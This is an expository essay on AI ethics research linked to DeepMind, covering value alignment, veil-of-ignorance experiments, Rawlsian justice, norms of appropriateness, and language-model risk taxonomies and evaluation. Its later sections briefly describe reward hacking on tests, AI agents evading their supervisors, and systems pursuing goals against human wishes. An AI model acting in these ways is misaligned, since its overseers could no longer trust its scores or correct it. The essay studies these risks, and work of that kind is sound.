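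Published codes of AI ethics have a similar problem. Gabriel cites a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who compared 84 documents and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They also found that the documents differed on what these words meant and how to apply them. "Fairness" might require only an unbiased procedure, or it might also cover who gains and who loses from the technology. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and several regions, including Africa and Central Asia, were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus.

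### Adding up opinions

People who share few principles can still vote, or a machine can combine their preferences. Social choice theory studies the rules for combining votes and preferences, and its best-known results are discouraging.

Suppose three people must decide how an AI assistant should handle requests to transfer money to a betting account. It can refuse, warn the user and then obey, or obey without a warning. Ann, whose father gambled, ranks the options in that order. Ben likes the warning best and refusal least. Cara wants the assistant to obey without a warning, but she prefers refusal to a warning. Ann and Cara prefer refusing to warning, Ann and Ben prefer warning to obeying without one, and Ben and Cara prefer obeying without a warning to refusing, so every option loses to another by two votes to one.

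The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options must violate at least one of a few mild conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. Gabriel adds that individuals' preferences are often inconsistent and change with the wording of the question.

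He is more hopeful about using votes and public discussion to settle an AI system's general principles. Citizens could delegate the detailed rules and vote only on what he calls, following the researcher Mahendra Prasad, the system's "constitution". Voting can also give principles legitimacy. A good argument may show that a principle is justified, but people who have actively endorsed it have a further reason to consider it binding.

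The weakness of voting is that somebody has to set up the vote and decide who takes part, whether individuals or states are represented, and how to count the votes. Voting on those questions only raises them again. Gabriel follows the economist Amartya Sen in saying that there is no perfect system, and that designing a decent one is an art.

### Choosing without knowing your place

Rawls's best-known idea is the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will hold under them. If they don't know whether they will be the gambler, his child or the bookmaker, they can't favour themselves. The veil also hides their moral beliefs, so they can't favour their own doctrine either.

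Gabriel expects that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose different principles for a personal assistant than for software that runs a welfare system. Still, he thinks they would probably want any AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would value human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off, so no system would count as value-aligned worldwide until it had benefited the world's poorest people.

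The obvious weakness of the veil of ignorance is that nobody goes behind it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is not a contract and can't bind anyone. Philosophers also disagree about what people would choose behind the veil. Researchers can partly test this by asking real people to choose before they know their position, as DeepMind did.

### The harvesting game

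For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and kept 2,101 after excluding those who failed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from separate fields. Some fields were dense and others sparse, and a bigger harvest earned a bigger bonus, up to £1.50. In most of the studies, the researchers told participants that the other three members were human, but they were bots.

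Each participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that would help the group. Under the maximising principle, the assistant would "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the dense fields. Under the prioritarian principle, it would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Participants in the control condition knew their field before choosing, while those in the veil condition found out afterwards.

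Weidinger and colleagues report the veil's effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of choosing the prioritarian principle behind the veil divided by the odds without it. For example, if 50 per cent chose that principle without the veil, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent chose it behind the veil.

| Study | What was different | People recruited | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
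| 1 | Basic version with bar charts | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat, preregistered | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time game, preregistered | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant effect |

The first study's estimate of a large effect is very imprecise. The second and third studies are more reliable because they were much larger and the researchers had published their plans in advance. They suggest that the veil makes a real but moderate difference.

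After the harvest, the researchers assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They were most interested in participants whose original principle had helped them but would no longer do so. Among these participants in the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil kept it, compared with 30 per cent in the control condition. Of those who had chosen the maximising principle, only 29 per cent in the veil condition and 33 per cent in the control condition kept it. The veil also made people more likely to keep their choices in the first and third studies, but it had no detectable effect in the fourth and fifth.

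This seems to match Rawls's prediction that people would keep endorsing their choice once the veil lifted. But the extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by sticking to a principle. The result from the real-time game also rests on a minority of its players, because the researchers had to exclude 421 of the 707 participants from that analysis. Those players' skill or effort had taken their harvests outside the expected range for their fields.

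### Two reasons to help the worst-off

People might choose the prioritarian principle because they care about fairness or because they are afraid of getting the worst field, and it is hard to tell these motives apart.

| Field | Trees without help | Prioritarian principle | Maximising principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 36 |
| 4 | 36 | 36 | 49 |
| Average | 18.5 | 23.25 | 24.5 |
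| Lowest | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Suppose you have a one in four chance of getting each field. If you want the most trees on average, you choose the maximising principle, which gives an average of 24.5 trees instead of 23.25. A Rawlsian chooses the prioritarian principle because it leaves the worst-off person with 16 trees instead of 4. The Rawlsian's rule is called maximin because it maximises the minimum. You and the Rawlsian have the same information but choose differently, so the veil alone doesn't determine the answer.

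Now suppose each extra tree matters less to you than the one before, and your satisfaction equals the square root of your harvest. Your average satisfaction is (4 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 4.75 under the prioritarian principle and (2 + 3 + 6 + 7) / 4 = 4.5 under the maximising one. You would therefore choose the prioritarian principle, which helps the worst-off, even if you cared only about yourself.

In a 1975 reply to Rawls, the economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind the veil, with an equal chance of being anybody, should maximise average utility. He thought maximin was absurd because a person who followed it in ordinary life would turn down a much better job in another city for fear of the plane crashing. In the example, a follower of Harsanyi agrees with the Rawlsian only while the numbers stay close. If the maximising principle produced 64 and 100 trees in the two best fields, its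 average satisfaction would rise to 5.75 and he would switch to it, but the Rawlsian would not switch however large those harvests became.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contrasts two possible objectives for a machine, maximising the average utility people assign to outcomes and maximising the lowest, and warns that helping only the least contented may be politically unrealistic. Another difficulty with the second objective is that the least contented person may be rich and hard to please, which is one reason Rawls measured advantage by goods such as income and rights instead of satisfaction.

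Weidinger and colleagues used questionnaires to try to tell whether concern for fairness or fear of risk explained participants' choices behind the veil of ignorance. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices, and political views for even less. Whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that fairness influences these choices more than risk does.

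This evidence is suggestive, but the comparison is biased towards fairness as the explanation. Participants explained their choices afterwards, so some may have given a respectable reason for a choice they made out of caution. An explanation of a particular choice will also tend to match that choice better than an answer to a general question about taking risks. The fourth study is another reason for doubt, because people who knew that the other players were bots still chose to help the worst-off more often behind the veil, even though nobody else stood to benefit. They may have been acting fairly out of habit, or insuring themselves against being the worst-off.

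The experiment is also a loose test of Rawls. His imagined parties don't know the odds of ending up in each position, and they are choosing the terms of their whole lives. He thought it would be reckless to gamble with those, whereas gambling over the experiment's £1.50 bonus is harmless. Participants also had only two principles to choose from. Many who voted to help the worst-off might have preferred a mixed rule that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the average. Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for such rules in earlier experiments, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing similar ones for AI.

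The experiment can't establish that an AI system ought to help the worst-off. If Harsanyi is right, most participants behind the veil may have chosen badly, and a large sample wouldn't correct the mistake. Weidinger and colleagues accept that data can't settle a moral question. Their findings are still useful to anyone designing a real procedure, because they show that ordinary people can use something like the veil in about ten minutes, that it moves their choices away from immediate self-interest, and that many of them stand by the result.

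### AI and distributive justice

Rawls also thought a just society would adopt certain principles of distributive justice, which concern how it divides rights, opportunities and wealth. Gabriel (2022) applies these principles directly to AI in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*. Rawls meant them for the "basic structure", which includes the constitution, the economy and other major institutions. Outside it, people are mostly free to pursue their own aims.

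Gabriel argues that people and technology acting together make up the basic structure of society, and that AI is increasingly part of it. Courts use AI to assess defendants, welfare agencies to decide who gets help, and banks to decide who gets a loan. Such programs can change what they measure. For example, when a lender's software labels someone a risk, the lender charges more, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

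Gabriel thinks that AI in these settings meets both of Rawls's grounds for regulating an institution. Left alone, many separate transactions can produce so much inequality that the poor must accept whatever terms the powerful offer. The first ground is that institutions have to counteract this, and AI now does part of that work. The second is that institutions profoundly affect people's chances in life, as these AI systems do.

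Four requirements follow:

- **Publicity.** Citizens must be able to know and accept how major institutions shape their lives. A company's private goals aren't enough to justify using AI in a court, and developers should test their systems beforehand and explain the results in non-technical language.
- **Basic liberties.** Officials must apply public rules impartially, and so must the software they use. Gabriel thinks a right to privacy may now belong among these liberties.
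- **Fair equality of opportunity.** People of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects, whatever their race, sex or class. Software that merely treats applicants alike may fall short, and may need to counteract disadvantages that began elsewhere.
- **The difference principle.** Inequalities must work to the greatest advantage of the least advantaged.

The difference principle is the most demanding. If a welfare agency's poorest claimants wait 30 days for a decision, the agency can't adopt a program that makes them wait 35, however much it shortens the average wait. On Gabriel's reading, a program that cuts their wait to 25 days isn't good enough either if another would cut it to 20. The government can't always make up for a worse system with money later, because people also lose standing and self-respect.

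Rawls, however, meant the difference principle to apply to the basic structure of society as a whole. Suppose the 25-day program were much cheaper and the agency spent the savings on housing for the same claimants. They might end up better off than with the fastest program. Judging each system separately could therefore leave the people the principle is supposed to protect worse off.

Philosophers also disagree about how far the basic structure extends. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that some limit it to institutions with the legal power to coerce, which would leave out private companies. Gabriel finds the case for including search engines and recommendation systems inconclusive, since they affect people deeply but may not do the balancing that Rawls had in mind. He argues that their makers still have a duty not to undermine just institutions, and that the public may be entitled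 to a justification for any technology with a large enough effect.

Another objection is that Rawls wrote for a different purpose. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) criticises researchers for using principles about institutions to judge individual actions, and points out that Rawls offered an ideal theory, not one for regulating present conditions. Gabriel can answer the first criticism, since he argues that some AI systems are parts of institutions. The second is harder to answer, because an engineer can't work out from a principle for a fair society how much to correct for existing unfairness.

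The 2022 essay is also in some tension with Gabriel's earlier position. In 2020 he wanted people to find principles they could all accept, but in 2022 he wrote that for AI in the basic structure, the goal of alignment "is not an open question". Yet many reasonable people reject the difference principle, including libertarians who think people are entitled to whatever they earn fairly.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

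Gabriel returned to procedures in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), a paper with Geoff Keeling published in *Philosophical Studies*. Gabriel and Keeling criticise two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They consider both incomplete because neither gives enough guidance when a system works in many settings and affects several parties. They also think both have the wrong kind of justification, since neither adequately reflects the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects.

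In moral philosophy, a claim is roughly something that a particular person is owed. If a hospital has one spare bed and a surgeon who recovers in it would go on to save many lives, that is a reason to give her the bed, but it doesn't by itself mean she is owed it. If the hospital promised the bed to another patient, he has a claim on it, and the hospital wrongs him in particular if it ignores that claim. Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI must be justifiable to everyone whose life its actions influence, so people can have claims on a system they have never used.

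In the example of Tom's assistant, Tom has a claim to control his own money, his children have a claim to support from it, and his landlord has a claim to the rent. Telling the assistant to be helpful and harmless doesn't resolve the conflict between these claims, because helping Tom may harm the children. The bookmaker would like Tom's £4,100 but has no claim to it before Tom bets. Asking who is owed what at least excludes some preferences, such as the bookmaker's, that a simple count would include.

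The assistant still needs principles for weighing the claims that remain, and Gabriel and Keeling propose using fair processes to choose those principles. This develops Gabriel's 2020 view, which argued for aligning AI with values and looked separately for ways to choose them. In the newer account, the principles are the right target because the process that produced them is fair. A system can therefore be misaligned even if it pleases its user and does no obvious harm, because it may follow principles that its makers could not justify to the people it affects.

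How much guidance this gives is less certain. One abstract of the paper offers a "complete set of principles", while the abstract for Gabriel's January 2025 talk at Oxford offers only a "fuller" set (University of Oxford, *A Matter of Principle?*, 2025). The more modest wording seems wiser, because people who disagree about morality will also disagree about what they owe one another, and so about which claims are valid.

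People may also disagree about how strong the claims are. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that takes up Gabriel's approach, draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. That is easy with money but hard with a single job or hospital bed. The talk proposes adding some randomness, so that a person with a slightly weaker claim has a smaller chance instead of none. Randomness matters more when many institutions use the same software, because a candidate who narrowly loses at one would otherwise lose at all of them.

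An AI assistant can't consult everyone affected each time it answers a question. According to resource-rational contractualism, a proposal from psychology, people estimate what everyone affected would agree to and put more effort into the estimate when more is at stake. Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* that a version centred on impartial deliberation could both identify principles for AI and help a system reason efficiently. This would avoid much of the need for negotiation, but the system would be judging what people would have accepted.

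### Starting from local norms

Other researchers at DeepMind doubt that general principles are the place to begin. Joel Leibo studies how groups of artificial agents learn to cooperate. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), he and his colleagues start instead from how people behave. We act differently with friends than at the office, and mostly we don't derive this from a moral theory. We ask, often without noticing, what someone like us does in a situation like this. Other people's approval and disapproval sustain these norms, which change over time.

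The same would apply to AI. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for one that handles customer complaints. On this view, designers should learn the norms of a setting, much as a new employee learns how an office works, and build systems that can follow them.

Leibo and colleagues made the disagreement with mainstream alignment research explicit in a 2025 paper that compares social progress to sewing a patchy, polychrome quilt. They think much of the field relies on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They reject it as a basis for design and treat lasting disagreement as normal. They argue that AI should fit its context, communities should be able to customise it, its norms should keep adapting, and many overlapping authorities should govern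 it. These measures are meant to help people live together by managing their conflicts rather than removing them.

This criticism applies more to people who want to discover the true morality than to Gabriel, who also expects disagreement to last. But he still wants principles that everyone can endorse, at least for AI, while Leibo and colleagues think that people can cooperate without them, as neighbours with incompatible religions do when they agree on parking.

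The appropriateness view suits ordinary cases well, and it may be easier to apply because designers can observe norms. But an observed norm may be unjust. If a community expects women to obey their husbands, an assistant that follows that norm will help enforce it. Gabriel had raised the same problem for systems that follow a society's own principles. Dividing authority among many groups would help if a woman could turn to another group, but her ability to leave would need a guarantee, which looks very much like a general principle.

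It can also be hard to say which community's norms should apply. Tom belongs to a family that hates gambling and an online forum that celebrates it. An assistant that adopts the norms of its setting would treat the same transfer differently depending on where he asked.

The two approaches can be partly combined. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report by Gabriel and others, proposes that principles for AI should come from fair public deliberation and allows them to vary with local customs. A small set of general protections, with local norms applying within those limits, seems more plausible than either view alone. People would still have to agree on where the protections stop, and much of the argument would be about that.

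### Who runs the procedure?

Someone has to carry out all these proposals. In the harvesting game, DeepMind's researchers decided which two principles to offer, and the company's own ethics committee approved the studies. That is proper for an experiment, but if the company used the result to govern a product, its choice of options would have determined much of the outcome, and the people affected would never have given it that power.

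A fair procedure doesn't automatically have authority. If a panel of strangers behind a veil of ignorance drew up an excellent budget for your household, you might adopt it, but you wouldn't be obliged to. Gabriel recognises this when he distinguishes justifying a principle from endorsing it, and he thinks powerful national or global systems may need both. A hypothetical choice behind the veil can justify a principle, but it doesn't show that anyone endorses it. A vote can, though only for the people who were entitled to take part.

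According to *Paper in AI & Society* (2025) from MINT, a research group to which both belong, Schuster and Kilov examined crowdsourced moral judgments, training from human feedback and Constitutional AI. They argue that none of these current methods gives morally controversial outputs enough political legitimacy, or enough reason to believe that the outputs are correct. The problem is most serious where AI affects whole institutions, such as courts and hospitals, because a defendant, for example, can't opt out of a risk score the way a person can stop using a chatbot whose opinions they dislike.

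Governments have a better claim to decide than companies do, at least where citizens can vote them out. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* puts governments in "pole position" for making laws about AI. But a majority can still oppress people, and a national government has no mandate from foreign users. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare leaving the decision to those affected with leaving it to experts in ethics. They find that neither is sufficient alone, and favour combining expert judgment and public participation, with safeguards against anyone monopolising AI.

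Even a legitimate body would have to leave much of the work of applying its principles to the people who label training data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares these annotators to judges who interpret vague laws, except that judges work under far more scrutiny. When two principles conflict, an annotator who cares most about reducing a patient's anxiety may prefer a different answer from one with other priorities. The model learns from these decisions, whatever the public agreed to. The paper measures how annotators implicitly ranked the principles in two widely used training datasets. It also warns of "alignment-washing", in which an official list of principles gives a false impression that a system is ethical.

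Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that interpretation is unavoidable, because general principles rarely settle how they apply to a case. Some of that interpretation can be seen only in the answers a model gives once people are using it. An auditor who tests the model on a fixed collection of text may miss failures if its answers to users are different. A citizens' assembly that wanted to know whether a company had followed its principles would therefore have to examine what the model was telling people.

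## How did the researchers classify and measure the harms of language models?

DeepMind's sociotechnical researchers decided what to look for in a model's output by starting with harm, whereas Gabriel and his co-authors mostly start with principles. The sociotechnical researchers asked who suffers a harm, how it comes about and who could have prevented it.

### Who holds power, and who bears the harm?

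*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, sets out some of the thinking behind this approach. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind and Png at Oxford, and they presented the paper as their personal views. Its central idea is coloniality, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. After a colony becomes independent, people in the old centres of power can still decide whose labour is cheap and whose knowledge counts. Mohamed and colleagues think technology companies now resemble those centres.

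Mohamed and colleagues look for coloniality in five places: automated decisions about people, the labelling of training data, the testing of unfinished products, AI policy and development aid. Many data labellers, for example, live in former colonies and earn very little. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection there was weaker than in Britain. It planned to use them later in British and American elections. The researchers ask why this drew international attention only once it affected Western democracies.

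Mohamed and colleagues also discuss a program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It judged patients' needs by what their care had cost, and it rejected Black patients more often than white ones. An engineer might call cost a poor proxy for need. The researchers also ask why anyone chose it, and point out that the health systems buying such programs cared more about reducing costs than about racial inequality.

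On value alignment, Mohamed and colleagues cite Gabriel and ask whose values a system represents and who has the power to put them there. They do not discuss Rawls, but their method differs from his veil of ignorance, which hides people's positions. They want those positions in view because the history of a group's position helps explain why companies test products on it. They are also wary of universal ethics, which they think often generalises the views of whoever is dominant. Gabriel wants principles that everyone could accept, but they want people at the centre to learn from people at the margins, which they call reverse tutelage. In one of their examples, users exposed faults in a program that scores comments for toxicity, and its developers improved later versions.

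This approach is good at finding harms that a general principle might miss, but it helps less when claims conflict. Mohamed and colleagues accept that data labelling brings poor regions income and flexible work as well as exploitation. Their theory doesn't determine what wage or conditions would make the work fair, whereas a Rawlsian could at least propose a standard. Mohamed and colleagues also acknowledge that dividing the world into the powerful and the oppressed can oversimplify people's lives, and that scholars who do so risk speaking for people they meant to listen to.

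### Twenty-one risks

Isaac was also one of the 23 researchers who wrote DeepMind's first risk taxonomy, a classification of the ways a technology can cause harm. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues began the taxonomy, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), in autumn 2020 and finished it the following summer, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The group included Gabriel; Sean Legassick, who had launched the ethics unit with Harding; and the technical safety researchers Geoffrey Irving and Zachary Kenton.

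Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) presented a shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They explain that they held workshops at DeepMind to foresee possible risks, then searched the literature for any they had missed. They sorted the risks into six areas, mostly by how the harm arises, and separated observed risks from anticipated ones.

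| Area | How the harm arises | Observed by 2022 | Anticipated in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | The model repeats prejudices in its training text or works worse for some groups | Stereotypes; hate speech; exclusionary norms; worse performance in some languages | None |
| Information hazards | The model gives out true information that is private or dangerous | Leaks of private data | Correct guesses about private matters |
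| Misinformation | The model treats false statements as likely | False beliefs; injury or loss from bad advice | None |
| Malicious uses | People use the model to do harm | Cheaper disinformation | Cyberattacks; fraud; illegitimate surveillance |
| Human-computer interaction | Conversation makes the system seem human | Stereotypes in the design of assistants | Overreliance; users giving away private information; manipulation |
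| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | The models use energy and materials, and some groups gain more than others | Environmental damage | Inequality and worse jobs; lost income for artists; unequal access |

Both versions give the number of risks as 21. The 2021 version does list 21, but the 2022 version has headings for 20 (ten observed and ten anticipated) because the researchers had merged some risks and split another.

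Weidinger and colleagues traced misinformation, one of the six kinds of harm, to how language models are trained. A model's basic training rewards it for giving a high probability to sequences of words like those people write. But people often write things that are false, and a false sentence can look much like a true one, as "birds cannot fly" looks like "birds can fly". Even training only on true sentences wouldn't solve the problem, because the truth of some sentences, such as "I like you", depends on who is speaking. Weidinger and colleagues therefore doubted that larger models alone would be enough, and discussed systems that look up sources and cite them. Such systems have since become common, though a chatbot can still misread a source.

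The line between observed and anticipated risks is not sharp. Weidinger and colleagues call a risk observed if there is evidence of it in language models. They had direct evidence for stereotypes, since one study had found that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 per cent of test cases. For disinformation, they cited experiments in which people couldn't tell machine-written fake news from fake news written by humans, and a student who had used GPT-3 to write convincing fake news, but no organised campaign. For stereotypes in the design of assistants, they relied partly on a study of five South Korean voice assistants, which are a related technology. A risk could therefore count as observed once somebody had shown it to be real or at least feasible, regardless of how many people it had hurt.

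### A leaked phone number

Suppose a nurse's former partner posts her mobile number on a public forum. A company includes the forum in a language model's training text, and the model memorises the number. A stranger later asks the model about her, and it gives him the number. She may then face harassment, much as if someone had deliberately published her details, even though she never used the model.

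Leaks of sensitive information were an observed risk. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had output phone numbers and email addresses from its training text without malicious prompting, and a programming assistant based on GPT-3 had revealed working API keys, which give programs access to online services.

The taxonomy traces the harm back to its cause so that developers can see where to intervene. They could delete phone numbers from the text before training. They could also restrict who uses the model and for what. Between these two points, they could train the model with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from the result about a single record. In its simplest form, a training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

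Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives more protection. If ε is 0.1, adding the forum post can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent, so the model can hardly depend on that post. But if the former partner posted the number on 50 sites, protecting each post separately would help the nurse much less.

In 2022, researchers had fine-tuned only small language models this way, and Weidinger and colleagues did not know whether it would work for training a large model from scratch on web text. Google trained the billion-parameter VaultGemma from scratch this way in 2025, but reported that it performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

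Deleting the number would also not stop the model from guessing other private facts about the nurse. If she chats with it about her shifts, her bus route and her prescriptions, it may correctly infer where she lives and what illness she has, even if its training text contained nothing about her. A wrong guess could hurt her too if her employer believed it. Weidinger and colleagues therefore warn that knowing where a risk comes from is not always enough to work out how to fix it.

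Fixing one harm can also worsen another. Filters for toxic language wrongly flag the speech of marginalised groups more often than other speech, so a developer who uses them to remove hate speech may make the model worse for some of the people hate speech targets. This is a good reason to cover both risks in one document, where a developer fixing one is likely to see the other.

### Three layers of testing

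With a list of harms, developers know what to look for, but they still have to find out whether a particular model causes them. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, adapt an idea from safety engineering, where accidents often come from the way people and machines interact even though each part works as intended. They propose testing at three layers:

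- **Capability:** what the system and its components do, including what the training data contain and how often the system produces false or hateful output.
- **Human interaction:** what happens to people who use the system, and whether it works equally well for different groups.
- **Systemic impact:** what widespread use does to institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

Evaluators don't have to work through the layers in order. Economists can forecast a model's effects on jobs before a company releases it, and engineers can keep testing its output afterwards.

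Weidinger and colleagues then collected every test of social and ethical risks that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, if it had been used on a system that generates text, images, audio or video. Three-quarters of the tests dealt with text, only four with audio and none with video. Most tests of systems that handle several kinds of media were at the capability layer, and tests of human interaction and systemic impact were rare.

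Even the popular subjects were only partly covered. The researchers found 83 tests of representation harms, such as stereotyping, but 60 covered only text and 17 per cent dealt with links between gender and occupation. They found tests for gender and skin colour but not for prejudice about age, disability, religion, nationality or social class. The survey could include only tests its compilers knew of, and researchers have published many more since, so these numbers describe the field in 2023. But the imbalance was so large that a few missed papers probably wouldn't have changed it.

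The researchers trace one harm, misinformation, through all three layers. At the capability layer, testers can check a model's statements against an encyclopedia or use TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. But a false output, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, may be harmless, and a real photograph with a false caption can mislead thousands of people.

At the human-interaction layer, testers ask whether people believe what they read. Several studies found that machine-written misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. Warning labels can also backfire, because when only some false items carry them, people may trust the unlabelled items more.

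Suppose one model gives false answers 2 per cent of the time and users believe half of them, while a second gives false answers 1 per cent of the time but writes so well that users believe them all. A capability test would rank the second model as twice as safe, even though both mislead users in 1 per cent of their answers.

At the systemic layer, researchers can track trust in the media across a population, or measure how much public information is synthetic. One team compared places with more and less access to ChatGPT by their activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. If people stop writing answers in public, everyone has less reliable information to draw on, even if every chatbot user gets a correct answer. Such effects are hard to prove, and the proof may come too late for a developer to act.

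Weidinger and colleagues put this case together from separate studies, some of them about social media. It shows convincingly that researchers can study misinformation at each layer, but it doesn't include results for any one system tested at all three.

### What testing can miss

A test may also fail to measure what it is named for. One test of stereotyping included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon", an association that isn't insulting. And if developers run a test every week and adjust the model until its score improves, the score stops being good evidence of safety, as with reward hacking. Weidinger and colleagues recommend that people independent of the developer keep some tests secret.

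They also argue that every test involves moral choices, since someone decides which harms to measure, how to measure them and what result is safe enough. They want groups of experts, democratic institutions or fair public discussion to set the thresholds for safety. Setting these thresholds fairly is a version of Gabriel's problem of how to choose principles fairly.

### What a taxonomy can't decide

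A taxonomy can prompt a team that would otherwise have tested only for offensive language to consider privacy too. It can also help assign responsibility. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues placed much of the responsibility on the organisations that train the models, because few others had the access, skill or money to examine them. In 2023, they divided it by layer of evaluation, so that model developers would be mainly responsible for testing capabilities, application developers for studying users, and governments and other outside bodies for assessing the effects on society.

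The taxonomy doesn't provide probabilities or priorities. If a model has a billion conversations, a fault that sends someone to a closed shop once in a thousand conversations wastes a million people's time. A fault that leads to a fatal dose of medicine once in ten million conversations kills 100 people. A taxonomy could list each fault as a single row under misinformation. To choose which to fix first, a company needs estimates of frequency and severity, and a moral view about how to compare deaths with wasted time. The 2021 paper explicitly does not weigh the benefits of language models against their risks.

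An outside critique, *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), calls such taxonomies "invaluable for mapping the harm landscape" but too broad for assessing individual risks. False information may be a high risk when someone asks about politics and a low one when someone is writing fiction, so assessors can't apply a whole taxonomy unchanged to every product. Weidinger and colleagues largely accept this point in their three-layer framework. They use nearly the same example, a news service and a creative writing tool, and propose running the same test on both with different thresholds.

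The choice of scope also has drawbacks. The 2021 and 2022 versions cover the operation of language models and leave out most harms from training them, including the working conditions of the people who label data. Those workers were central to *Decolonial AI*, which Isaac had co-written a year before the 2021 version. The 2023 paper covers them by listing exploitative data sourcing as a risk.

### Which warnings came true?

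The 2023 paper marks each of its examples as real or hypothetical, so readers can use it as an early check on the anticipated risks. The researchers cited real cases of scammers imitating the voices of people their victims trusted, and of illustrators facing lower pay. They also cited a press report about a chatbot that had encouraged a user to harm himself, though a single report can't establish how much the chatbot contributed. Their examples of hacking, overreliance and damage to creative work were still hypothetical.

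Evidence on two of those appeared in 2025. In November, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. In October, OpenAI had estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and attachment isn't always harmful, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.15 per cent is a great many people.

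The effects of language models on artists' incomes and on inequality are harder to establish, because many other things affect both. Overall, the taxonomy was a good guide to the kinds of harm that would appear, but it gave no dates or frequencies, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

### Loss of control

The most serious omission is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depended on superintelligence or on capabilities they expected to be several years away, and referred readers to the AI safety literature. Leaving them out was reasonable for a paper about the language models of 2021, especially since Kenton, one of its authors, was working separately on the alignment of language agents.

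However, the exclusion relied on a forecast of what was far off, and within about four years companies were selling AI agents that could operate a computer on their own. A manager who used the taxonomy as a checklist could also have thought that a risk was left out because it had been judged small.

In the 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues argue that the risks that concern the AI ethics and AI safety communities increasingly come from the same systems over the same period, and that the paper's framework can cover both. The framework works well for dangerous information, where testers can check whether a model will produce instructions for a biological weapon, how hard the instructions are for a person to use, and how the resulting pathogen might spread.

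Loss of control fits less easily into this scheme. The paper's definition of harms to human autonomy mentions systems "circumventing meaningful human control", but the four risks listed under it are misuse of a person's likeness, manipulation, overreliance and the exploitation of people's work. The middle layer focuses on people who use a system or see its output, but an agent that evades its supervisors may do harm without persuading any user of anything. Testers could adapt the layer by studying whether supervisors notice the evasion, though the paper doesn't develop such a test.

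Other researchers have since produced many more classifications. Ai2's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* collects some of them. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) classifies harms by what they affect instead of how they arise. The classification most clearly based on DeepMind's is the AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere released in 2024. They started with the six areas of the 2022 version and added a seventh for failures of AI systems themselves, which includes systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes.

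## How did philosophy enter the design and testing of chatbots?

A chatbot could avoid every harm in DeepMind's risk taxonomy and still be useless. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) worried that developers who removed harms one at a time would fix particular faults without asking what good speech is. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote much of their paper, *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, while she was at DeepMind, and the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published it in April 2023.

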